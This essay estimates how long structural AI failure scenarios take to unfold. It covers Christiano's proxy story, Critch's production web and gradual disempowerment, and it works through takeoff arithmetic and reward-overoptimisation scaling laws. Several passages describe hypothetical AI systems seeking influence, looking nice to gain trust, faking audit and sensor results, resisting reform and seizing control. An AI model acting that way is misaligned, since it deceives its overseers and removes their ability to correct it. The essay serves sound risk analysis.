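# How much time structural AI failure stories need to unfold

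## The three stories and what it means for one to take time

Structural failure stories are accounts of how artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe without any single machine or person seizing control. In these stories, incentives lead firms, governments and ordinary buyers to make choices that each look sensible at the time but together produce a world that people no longer control. In the more familiar picture of AI risk, one powerful system deceives its makers, then overpowers everybody at once. Because the structural stories have no such moment, people often assume that they need decades of economic change and that there will be time to deal with them later.

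Three of these accounts are detailed enough to analyse. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told the story of optimised proxies in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, as the number of reported crimes is for actual safety. In his story, AI becomes extremely good at improving the measured number, the number diverges from what people wanted, and human intentions have less and less influence on where society goes.

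Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described the production web in his 2021 *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In this story, companies automate their management and engineering because their competitors do, start trading mostly with one another, and end up forming a network that can run without human input. "Multipolar" in the title describes a world with several AI developers or AI-equipped powers of comparable strength, none able to dictate to the rest.

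The most recent of the three stories is gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today in large part because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. When machines can supply those things more cheaply, that need goes away, and institutions drift from human interests without anyone deciding that they should.

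The texts give little information about how long each story takes, and the time spans they mention measure different things. Critch writes that software and robots replace nearly all the workers at most production web companies "within a few years", but that is one step in the middle of his story. Christiano says he is scared "even if we have several years", but he is referring to the pace of AI progress, not the time a society takes to go off course. The word "gradual" in Kulveit and colleagues' title describes the size of the steps, and a long series of small steps could take a century or eighteen months.

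### A starting date, a duration and four milestones

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up when a change begins with how long it lasts. Someone who says a structural failure is thirty years off may mean that it will begin next year and take twenty-nine years, or that it will begin in twenty-eight years and take two. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes a passage in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sets out the two questions as a grid. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) could arrive soon or far in the future, and the climb from there to much more powerful systems could be quick or slow, in any combination. The essay, a sympathetic reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning by two outsiders, argues that an early start makes a slow climb more likely, because the few companies now at the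 frontier can coordinate more easily and there may be less unused computing power for a new system to exploit suddenly. A commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow climb, because the pace depends mostly on the technology.

A duration also needs a start and an end, and each of the three stories contains at least four events that could serve as one or the other. The dates below come from an invented case.

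| Milestone | What has happened by then | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| Broad replacement begins | AI takes over work in many occupations, beyond isolated tasks | 2028 |
| Dependence | Switching the systems off would interrupt food, payments or public services | 2030 |
| Point of no return | People can no longer reverse the change, whatever they decide | 2032 |
| Visible end | The loss is plain to everybody | 2045 |

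Two analysts who agree about every event in this history can still disagree about how long it took. One counts four years, from broad replacement to the point of no return in 2032, while the other continues to the visible end and counts seventeen. Four is the useful number for judging how long people have to act, because the next thirteen years are too late to change the outcome, even if they are comfortable to live through.

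The point of no return is also the hardest of the four to put a date on. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defines it in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk", though he thinks it will probably be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence. It might come years before anyone trains the most dangerous systems, if weaker ones have already sent things off course. The visible end is hard to date too. Christiano doubts that there will be a single moment when a consensus recognises the failure, and in a proxies story the official numbers may look good throughout.

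The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that even a slow catastrophe may need to be prevented early. The paper sorts threats to humanity's future into four groups, including "bangs" and "whimpers". Bangs are relatively sudden disasters that cause extinction. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or almost vanished. Bostrom's main example is the erosion of core values by evolutionary competition, which he granted might take a relatively long time. He argued that it still mattered for policy because near-term choices may decide whether civilisation starts down a path that leads there, and the process could be difficult or impossible to halt once it is under way.

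Bostrom also described a second whimper, slow conquest by an extraterrestrial civilisation, which he was content to leave to future generations because nothing anyone does now would affect it. Both whimpers are slow, but present choices bear on the outcome of the first. He had in mind a civilisation already far beyond ours, so his remark provides no number for the AI stories, but it does show that "this would take a long time" does not imply "this can wait".

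### How slow a "slow takeoff" is

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long that period lasts, not when it starts. The terms can still confuse readers because people use two different scales. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the scale from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Anyone who learned the terms from that book will take "slow" to mean at least decades.

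Christiano uses "slow" very differently. In 2018 he proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, so a four-year doubling means annual growth of about 19 per cent, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. Christiano took 3 per cent as the ordinary rate, at which doubling takes about 23 years. His slow takeoff is therefore a world economy growing about six times as fast as usual, and then faster still, rather than a change that takes decades.

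*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* suggests dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI part begins at 1 per cent of output and triples every year while the rest grows at 3 per cent. Total growth then runs at 5, 9, 19, 42, 86 and 137 per cent in successive years. This economy passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, since output more than doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, yet the whole process takes only six years. For the first two years, growth would look like no more than a strong boom. Christiano also expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled in two. The invented economy fails that condition, but about a decade is enough to satisfy it.

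A model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives a timeline in the same range using a different method. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that the model puts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The essay compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but too steep to ski safely. Progress can be both smooth and fast, and the structural stories require only that it be smooth.

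People disagree about whether world output is the right thing to watch. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a long discussion of the 2018 argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a far more abrupt catastrophe, rejected the premise that growth must climb first. He mainly expected growth of around 5 per cent a year until everyone dies. Part of his reason was that institutions delay the use of new technology. He pointed out that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time", so better design tools barely change when the vaccine reaches anyone. AI could become very capable without raising measured output much, because regulation and reluctance would limit its use.

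Kokotajlo objects to tying the point of no return to economic output. He argues that both are effects of advancing AI, but they may follow from different abilities and after different delays, so there is no particular reason for them to coincide. Speeding up the world economy takes new products, new factories and machines cheaper than the workers they replace, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to become the power behind a political faction.

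Kokotajlo points to the European empires as a precedent. They ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, well before world output began to climb steeply around 1850. A commenter disputed this with population figures. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500, already quick by historical standards, and by 0.39 per cent a year over the next two centuries, so growth was speeding up during the conquests. Kokotajlo conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought, but he maintained that the point of no return could come years before or after output accelerates.

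But his examples rely heavily on coups, wars and persuasion, where a small number of systems may be enough. The structural stories need machines to do the work in a large share of firms and offices, and it is hard to see how that could happen without affecting economic output. Growth is therefore probably a more useful indicator for them than for a takeover. Even so, people could infer from it that broad replacement had begun, but not how far off the point of no return was.

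The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine the number of contenders. Critch tells multipolar stories with both slow and fast takeoffs. But slow takeoffs tend to have more contenders because more developers have time to keep up, whereas a sudden jump could put one laboratory far ahead of the others.

### Calendar time, subjective time and compression

The years given so far are calendar years. Some writers on AI also use subjective time, which measures how much thinking gets done. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person does a century's worth of human thinking in one calendar year. If AI does most of the research, planning and negotiating in a society, four calendar years could contain more deliberation than several earlier centuries did.

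The same sequence of steps could be compressed into fewer calendar years. *The future will be weirder than that* says that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up could develop in about five years technologies that would otherwise take five hundred. That is right only if every step speeds up as much as the thinking does. If a tenth of those five hundred years goes on things that faster thinking cannot hurry, such as growing a crop, curing concrete or waiting for the results of a trial, those fifty years remain. The other 450 shrink to four and a half, for a total of 54.5 years, so a hundredfold gain in thinking speed makes the whole process only about nine times faster.

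The effect of a speed-up depends heavily on whether it is uniform. Suppose a structural failure takes twenty years at today's pace, and society needs four years to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Society then has time for five attempts at correction. If every step of the failure and the human response becomes five times faster, the failure takes four years and each attempt takes under ten months, so there is still time for five. If only the failure speeds up, there is time for one. An uneven speed-up can also help people. If the failure depends on steps that are hard to speed up, such as manufacturing robots that don't yet exist, while AI helps regulators think faster, society has time for more attempts.

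Kulveit and colleagues expect the harmful kind. They think AI may spread faster than regulators can adapt, and that culture may change faster than societies can build up what they call "antibodies", like the wariness people slowly developed towards spam and online radicalisation. They don't measure how much faster, and that ratio would determine the number of attempts.

Critch gives a reason to think the failures themselves can happen faster. He argues that processes like the production web can arise however fast or slow the agents inside them are, because competitive pressure keeps pushing in the same direction regardless of who takes which step, or when. If he is right, the mechanism has no fixed duration. The length of a structural story then depends on whichever necessary step is hardest to speed up, which might be managers becoming willing to hand over decisions, or building a robot.

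## How optimising measurable goals goes wrong, and over how long

Few steps in Christiano's story of optimised proxies are physically slow, and it can begin without any new kind of factory. It requires AI that is better at hitting measurable targets than at serving the purposes behind them, and organisations that reward hitting the targets. Weak forms of both already exist, so the story takes as long as it takes to get from those to a society that people can no longer steer.

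### How the drift builds up

Part I of *What failure looks like* starts by contrasting getting a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping him figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. To get his vote, someone can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of his behaviour and search it for an action that will make him vote for her. Trial and error can't achieve the second aim, because no result comes back soon enough to show which attempts succeeded, so the helper has to understand the question.

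Christiano's examples include raising the life satisfaction people report, which is easier than helping them live well, and increasing their wealth on paper, which is easier than increasing their real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning widens this gap in difficulty because it lets people test a huge number of strategies and keep those that score best.

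Optimising a proxy does little harm while the easiest way to improve it is to do what people wanted. For example, companies can raise profits by selling useful products. As optimisation gets stronger, Christiano expects profit to come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. He also expects police forces to reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they tried to use the money to change the world, their advisers would only make them believe that they had.

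People notice some of this and respond by improving the measures and restricting the worst abuses, which Christiano expects to work for a while. They start to lose control when the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning. They then need AI to design the repairs too, and the same problem arises in choosing that AI, because they have to judge it by its measurable results. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Millions of systems resist later attempts at reform, because each pursues a simple goal that the reform would set back.

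The important step for timing is the handover of the repair work, which happens when the world has become too complicated for people to audit without help. The argument doesn't tie this to a particular number of years, but faster technological change would bring it sooner.

### The sudden breakdown

Part II adds AI systems that seek influence. Developers train a system by searching through a vast number of programs and keeping those that score well. Some of those programs might aim to expand their own influence, and they would score well too, because a good score gets a system deployed. Christiano did not know how often this would happen, but he thought it very plausible by default, since many different goals make influence useful and few match the one developers intend. He also saw a reason for hope in the way developers modify successful systems gradually. A system might acquire roughly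 the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

Such systems would be hard to identify and remove. If people give more responsibility to the ones that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. People could build automated detectors, but training might produce detectors that seek influence themselves, for the same reason.

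Influence-seeking systems behave usefully for a long time, because that is how they gain influence. There are occasional failures, such as an automated company taking money and disappearing. Eventually society depends on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and from then on an influence-seeking system may gain more from a catastrophe than from cooperating. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then pushes a few systems into conditions unlike their training. They fail, the disturbance spreads to others, and people cannot regain control. People could also lose control without visible destruction, for example if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

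In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that incentives would change. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He added that society probably could not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day either, but that this does not make it likely. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that a joint failure may not need much coordination. He gave the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords in the same breakdown. He also said that AI systems might act early if they predicted that people would otherwise unite to take back influence from them, so a serious reform effort could make the crisis come sooner.

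Ngo later lowered his confidence in the scenario because the essay does not distinguish between shocks that society can recover from and shocks that it can't. This also makes it hard to say how long Part II would take. The collapse could be very quick, but the build-up lasts until automation is too widespread to replace in an emergency. A faster build-up would leave every part of the mechanism in place.

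### Christiano's own dates

Christiano wrote in the comments that "Part I is misleading" about how long the drift would last in calendar time. It reads as if the drift could last for generations, and its closing sentence refers to humanity's future spread through the stars. He expected potentially catastrophic AI "to come only shortly before the singularity (in calendar time)", meaning the point at which technological progress and growth become explosive. Part I describes the last period in which people could have done something, and someone watching from outside might see it pass quickly. If a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, existed in 2050, he was not sure that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049.

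Christiano was answering Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, who had complained that readers came away thinking no robot army ever appears. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover follows shortly afterwards. In the same thread on *What failure looks like*, he estimated the gap as "perhaps you have O(year)", meaning on the order of a year. The figure depends mostly on how early things go wrong.

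That year runs roughly from the point of no return to the visible end, which are thirteen years apart in the previous section's invented history. It excludes the time AI needs to spread through the economy beforehand. In a later exchange, Christiano said it was quite plausible that society would not invest massively in these problems until five to ten years before the singularity, which would leave little time to replace bad systems with better ones.

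### The 2021 story and its three years

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes events through which the drift could happen. Alignment is the work of making AI systems try to do what people want. In an "outer" failure, the systems pursue a natural extension of what their training rewarded, but the training rewarded the wrong thing.

The story opens with an investment boom in which AI runs factories, designs robots and chooses investments. People soon find they can't judge a factory design or a financial forecast on its merits, so they judge by results. The early failures are easy to understand. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. An AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report great quarterly results. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications to make everything look fine.

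People fix these problems by penalising fraud when they discover it and adding more cameras, audits and sensors. The systems learn to make sure that nothing will look wrong, even if people investigate later. As long as people understand what the sensors record, this is close to making sure that nothing is wrong. But machines gradually take over building and running the sensors. Some AI watchdogs give warnings, but a watchdog can always come up with a frightening story, and people lose the ability to tell real warnings from bogus ones. In the end, machines seize the data centres, fill the records with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who might intervene.

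Christiano mainly imagined this story in a world that takes three years to get from "kind of weird" to the singularity, which felt a bit fast to him. His own guess was three to thirty years, depending largely on what counts as weird. He thought a much faster takeoff would make the story much scarier, and a much slower one significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. This range is the clearest duration he gives for the proxies story, but it is a judgement. He also built the story on assumptions he considered unlikely: that alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expects.

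He expects a better outcome mainly because, as he told a commenter, future people should have a long subjective time to work on these problems and should make much more progress than they do in the story. But the extra thinking helps only if people can check and use it. In the story, the speed-up is uneven. AI tutors make people better educated than ever, but human understanding still lags far behind the automated world.

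### Whether a half-controlled society could last

Shulman doubted that the drift would last long under any timetable. He argued in the comments on *What failure looks like* that the states between control and loss of control are unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse things like Facebook's maximisation of clicks. If they have lost the power to reverse such things, they go on to lose nearly all control. He allowed for one lasting mixture, in which AI systems have taken over some countries, say the United States and China, while Japan's AI and robot army remain under human control.

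One commenter questioned the hopeful half of this because a somewhat aligned system asked to solve alignment may also aim at the wrong thing. People would therefore need to be able to check its solutions, and if they could, supervising AI would already be relatively easy. The word "immediately" is also right only if institutions act as soon as they have the tools.

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives five reasons why people might not correct AI systems that optimise flawed measures. Whoever gives up a profitable system first loses out to competitors. People who benefit from the systems lobby against restrictions. It is unclear whether anything is wrong, because the official measures keep improving. Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them. Finally, the systems themselves may oppose changes, since a change would lower their scores.

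Clarke thinks the first three cause delay and the last two could make the situation permanent. Most of the five would still operate over a few years. Competition works at any speed, and ambiguity probably gets worse when there is less time for evidence to accumulate. Losing skills takes longer. If medical schools closed tomorrow, there would still be experienced doctors for decades. But dependence can set in before everyone has forgotten the old methods, once too few people could take over quickly. A city might still have some horses, for example, but not enough to deliver its food.

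The historical cases in Clarke are much slower. In 1769 the Māori were the only people in New Zealand, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, because tribes without guns suffered devastating losses to those that had them. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. The process took about a century, partly because settlers had to arrive by ship. Software doesn't have that delay, so the case is better evidence for the mechanism than for how long it would take with AI.

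Christiano later said that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes locked in. If so, Parts I and II belong to the same story. The drift in Part I weakens people's ability to steer, and the systems in Part II make that loss permanent by resisting correction. Without that resistance, the drift could last longer, but people would also have a better chance of reversing it.

### Other objections to Part I

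*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* doubts that people would keep using a tool that gives bad results. Its example is George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve many optimisation problems, and later used it to plan his diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. The essay argues that people usually explore what a new method is good for, find its limits and stop there, rarely causing large-scale harm.

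But Dantzig could see that the answer was absurd, and he could safely ignore it. Readers of the critique replied that Christiano's systems act on their own, and that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy. The critique is strong for the early years, when people can still recognise absurd answers and ignore them. It weakens as they lose the ability to recognise them.

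Another question in the critique is why the problem had not shown up by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already in wide use. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint, that Part I describes what has been happening for a long time. There is evidence of at least a mild version in human institutions. Clarke cites CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. These figures are rough, since they come from a podcast. People also caught the manipulation in this case, partly because officers could talk about it.

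Tobias Baumann, a researcher on long-term risks, asked why a generally intelligent system could not pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied under *What failure looks like* that nothing about AI in general prevents it. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with current methods, and getting past the problem would in some sense require solving alignment. He later added that systems might learn to pursue measurable goals over longer periods without learning to pursue what people really want. Training that works on tasks lasting from a second to a month already spans about six powers of ten, and extending it to two years adds only about one more. Moving from measurable to unmeasurable goals is a different kind of step, and extending training to longer tasks does not guarantee it.

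Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected Part I to be solved by default, because AI could also improve human reasoning. Christiano's three-year world depends on AI not improving human reasoning fast enough, and Shah's objection gets stronger as the period gets longer.

### What over-optimisation looks like in a language model

Researchers can measure on a small scale how a proxy diverges from the goal it stands for. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise for it too strongly.

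Human judgements are expensive, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" replaced them with the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which it treated as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the study used most of those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. It then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the 6-billion-parameter model's score changed.

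The simplest method was best-of-*n* selection, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the selected answers differ statistically from the starting model's usual output. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the true score, counted from the starting model's average, is

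R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

The number α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). At *d* = α/β the gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than with no optimisation. The formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

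The proxy's own score keeps rising while the true score falls. Someone who saw only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

Simple measurement error cannot explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing the highest proxy scores still raises the true score, though by less than the proxy indicates. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall requires either a different kind of noise or some other failure of the proxy. This matters for Part I because simple noise would only make a society's gains from AI smaller than measured, whereas a fall in the true score would leave it worse off.

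Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, is *d*(α − β log *d*), and its curve also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits training methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) concluded in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the amount of safe optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the amount of human feedback developers collect. If K is the KL divergence that developers allow and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Going much beyond K ≈ log M adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted their experimental results closely, although they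 too used a large reward model in place of people.

Extra feedback helps little because K grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, 1,000 comparisons support a K of about 6.9. Doubling *d* means quadrupling K, which takes 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion.

### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, where an AI's reward includes only some of the features a person cares about. The paper derives the conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely makes the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low.

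Whether optimising a proxy does harm depends on how welfare combines the things people value. Suppose a city divides 10 units of money between fast police responses, which the proxy measures, and public trust, which it doesn't. An optimiser moves all the money to response times. If welfare is the sum of the two amounts, it stays at 10. But if welfare is the sum of their natural logarithms, people badly need some of each. An even split then gives 3.2, a 9–1 split gives 2.2, and a 9.99–0.01 split gives −2.3, and welfare falls without limit as spending on trust approaches zero.

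The result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore depends on a shortage of resources and on optimisation that continues "indefinitely", which doesn't specify a number of years. Rapid growth could relax the shortage for a while, which is consistent with Christiano's expectation that people really will get richer at first. In the model, welfare can also end up higher if the person can update the proxy over time.

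### Putting the curve on a calendar

The experiments measure the amount of optimisation rather than time, so estimating when the true score peaks requires assuming how fast optimisation proceeds. If *d* grows by a fixed amount *r* each year, the true score peaks after α/(2β*r*) years. With the invented values α = 2 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 4.

| | Slow: *r* = 0.4 a year | Fast: *r* = 4 a year |
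|---|---|---|
| True score peaks | after 10 years | after 1 year |
| Whole gain has gone | after 20 years | after 2 years |
| Fall from peak to that point | 4 | 4 |
| Annual reviews by the peak | 10 | 1 |

Increasing the pace *r* tenfold makes the score fall by the same amount in a tenth of the time. Unless people review more often, they also get only a tenth as many chances to update the proxy.

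The true score is nearly flat around its peak, which makes it hard to spot when the score starts to fall. In the slow case, it stays within 4 per cent of the peak from year 8 to year 12, so even a reviewer who could see the true score would notice little change for four years. In the fast case, the same stretch lasts less than five months and could begin and end between two annual reviews.

People could not easily keep up by collecting more feedback, either. If K can safely grow only as fast as log M, the slow case needs roughly 9 million comparisons by year 10 and about 4 quadrillion by year 15.

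This curve is only an illustration when applied to a society. Nobody has measured α, β or *d* for a police force or an economy, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare two ways of optimising a language model, even when the model is the same. Societies also change their measures over time, whereas these experiments held the proxy fixed.

The steady pace is also an assumption, and ten times the computing power would not necessarily make *r* ten times as large. In best-of-*n* selection, increasing the number of answers from 1,000 to 10,000 raises *d* only from about 2.4 to 2.9. In reinforcement learning, *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so ten times as many steps a year would bring *r* close to the rate in the fast column. For a real institution, *r* would depend on how much of its work it hands to AI and how hard it optimises its metrics.

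## How automated firms come to trade without people, and how fast

Competition drives the whole process in Andrew Critch's production web, whereas in Christiano's story it is one of several reasons why people don't give up AI that optimises the wrong thing. Three of Critch's four versions of the story unfold over years, and the fourth takes about twelve months to get from a software release to self-multiplying factories.

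### From management software to a closed economy

Version 1a in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and even settle conflicts between them. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, and those that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind.

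Heavily automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals at once, so they trade more and more with one another. The group grows to include firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Together these firms can supply everything the group needs to keep running and expanding. One of them develops engineering software that improves the management software, and most of the companies soon replace all their human workers.

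Human-run banks are too slow for this trade, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would use for an audit. The courts don't help either, because antitrust cases mostly depend on showing harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies then no longer have a reason to please anyone, and their activity gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

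The blogger Scott Alexander had already used the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually disregards human values. Critch mainly added the claim that it hardly matters who carries out each step.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls a process with this property a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Critch points out that it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to hold back one member. Similarly, changing the rules for a whole industry might be easier than fixing or closing one company at a time.

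In version 1b, companies automate engineering before management. In version 1c, banks also automate and keep up with the trade, while regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose influence. When people ask governments to shut down this web of companies, governments can do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Version 1c ends the same way as 1a, although its regulators can see much more of what the companies do.

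In all three versions, competition acts as a control loop, a mechanism that pushes a system back on course after a disturbance. If one firm slows down, customers and investors move to a faster one. This is why Critch thinks such processes can arise at any speed. He makes the same point with a war between two countries that threaten to annihilate each other if attacked. A false alarm kills everyone whether machines launch the weapons or people launch them after a machine reports an attack.

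But he also says that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace. His claim about speed is therefore about whether the process starts. People's chances of stopping it can still depend heavily on how long it takes.

The strength of the control loop is also questionable. A reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* objected that the stories assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. But large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. The reviewer thought more detailed scenarios could resolve most of these problems.

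The timing could vary widely with how fast automated firms grow. As a rough calculation, suppose two firms start with equal sales, and the one that automates grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent. After five years the slower firm still has 24 per cent of their combined sales, and its share takes more than nine years to fall below 10 per cent. If the automated firm triples its sales every year instead, the slower firm's share falls below 10 per cent in about two years. Managers may also automate long before they lose their customers, because they and their investors can see the trend.

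### The fast version, date by date

Version 1d replaces ordinary companies with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that hold money and make contracts without human managers. A fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new digital currency, so it releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build DAOs, which arrange deals between businesses and take a cut.

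| Date in the story | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | CoinMart releases the currency and the software | Software |
| Days 30–60 | The number of DAOs grows from five to dozens | Software |
| By day 90 | DAOs buy computing time and learn to predict human institutions | Software, existing computers |
| Days 90–100 | DAO-run news sites begin leaking true information that makes companies readier to deal | Software |
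| By day 150 | DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company | Trade |
| Within six months | Work starts on mines, machines and defended facilities | Construction |
| Months 6–12 | A DAO buys property companies and builds free houses and farms | Trade, then construction |
| Start of year two | A DAO brokers nuclear disarmament, with armed drones visiting some leaders | Negotiation, manufactured drones |
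| The following months | Factories that build more factories spread over the Earth | Construction on a vast scale |

Almost everything in the first five months consists of software, messages and contracts. The slowest part is probably the human side of each deal, because a DAO can draft a contract in seconds but then has to wait for a company's purchasing department. The assumption that DAOs win over almost every major company by day 150 is a strong one, but the later steps would change little if this took three years.

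Another assumption is that CoinMart gives its program away, which allows several DAOs to grow up together. A company that kept such a powerful tool to itself might outgrow everyone else, and the story would then have one dominant actor.

Construction is harder to fit into the dates. The DAOs' research programs design most of the new machines between days 90 and 120, and companies must manufacture them and put them to work in mines soon afterwards. In the housing project, each team of ten carpenters, working with robots, finishes a house in six hours. Critch has 100,000 carpenters building 10,000 houses a day, which is correct if each team builds one house a day. That roughly equals the world's existing rate of urban construction, so the supply of building materials would have to about double within months. By the end of month twelve the project builds 100,000 houses a day, which would take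 about ten times as much material as building 10,000 a day.

People are pleased with all this. Some homeowners receive free cars, yachts or houses so that they won't press for regulation. Critch argues that governments would act much more slowly than in a pandemic, because a pandemic is obviously harmful and this looks beneficial. On day 150 companies could still cancel their contracts, though at great cost, so the point of no return probably falls between then and the spread of the factories in year two.

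### Five new factories a day

Each factory in the last stage takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. While they all keep running, the total multiplies by six daily, so one factory becomes 6^*n* factories after *n* days. If each occupies a hectare, the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land have room for 14.9 billion. Since 6^13 is about 13.1 billion, one factory would multiply enough to cover the land in just over thirteen days. Critch says these events take months, so even in his story the factories can't keep multiplying at this rate.

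Materials would probably run short much earlier. If each factory contained 1,000 tonnes of steel, those built on the fifth day would need about 6.5 million tonnes, more than the roughly 5 million tonnes the whole world currently makes in a day. The factories do their own mining, but mining and steelmaking would also have to grow sixfold every day.

Going from one factory to 14.9 billion takes about 34 doublings. At the rate Critch made up for the story, each doubling takes roughly nine hours, and the final stage, in which factories cover the land, lasts about two weeks. If each doubling took a month, this stage would last nearly three years, and if each took a year, 34 years. People could lose control well before the end of this stage, though, because a network of factories can become too well defended and too useful to shut down while it still covers a tiny part of the Earth.

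### A market failure at machine speed

Financial markets offer a real case of machines trading mainly with other machines. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares was briefly down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. Roughly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared and then mostly came back. The worst of the crash lasted less than half an hour.

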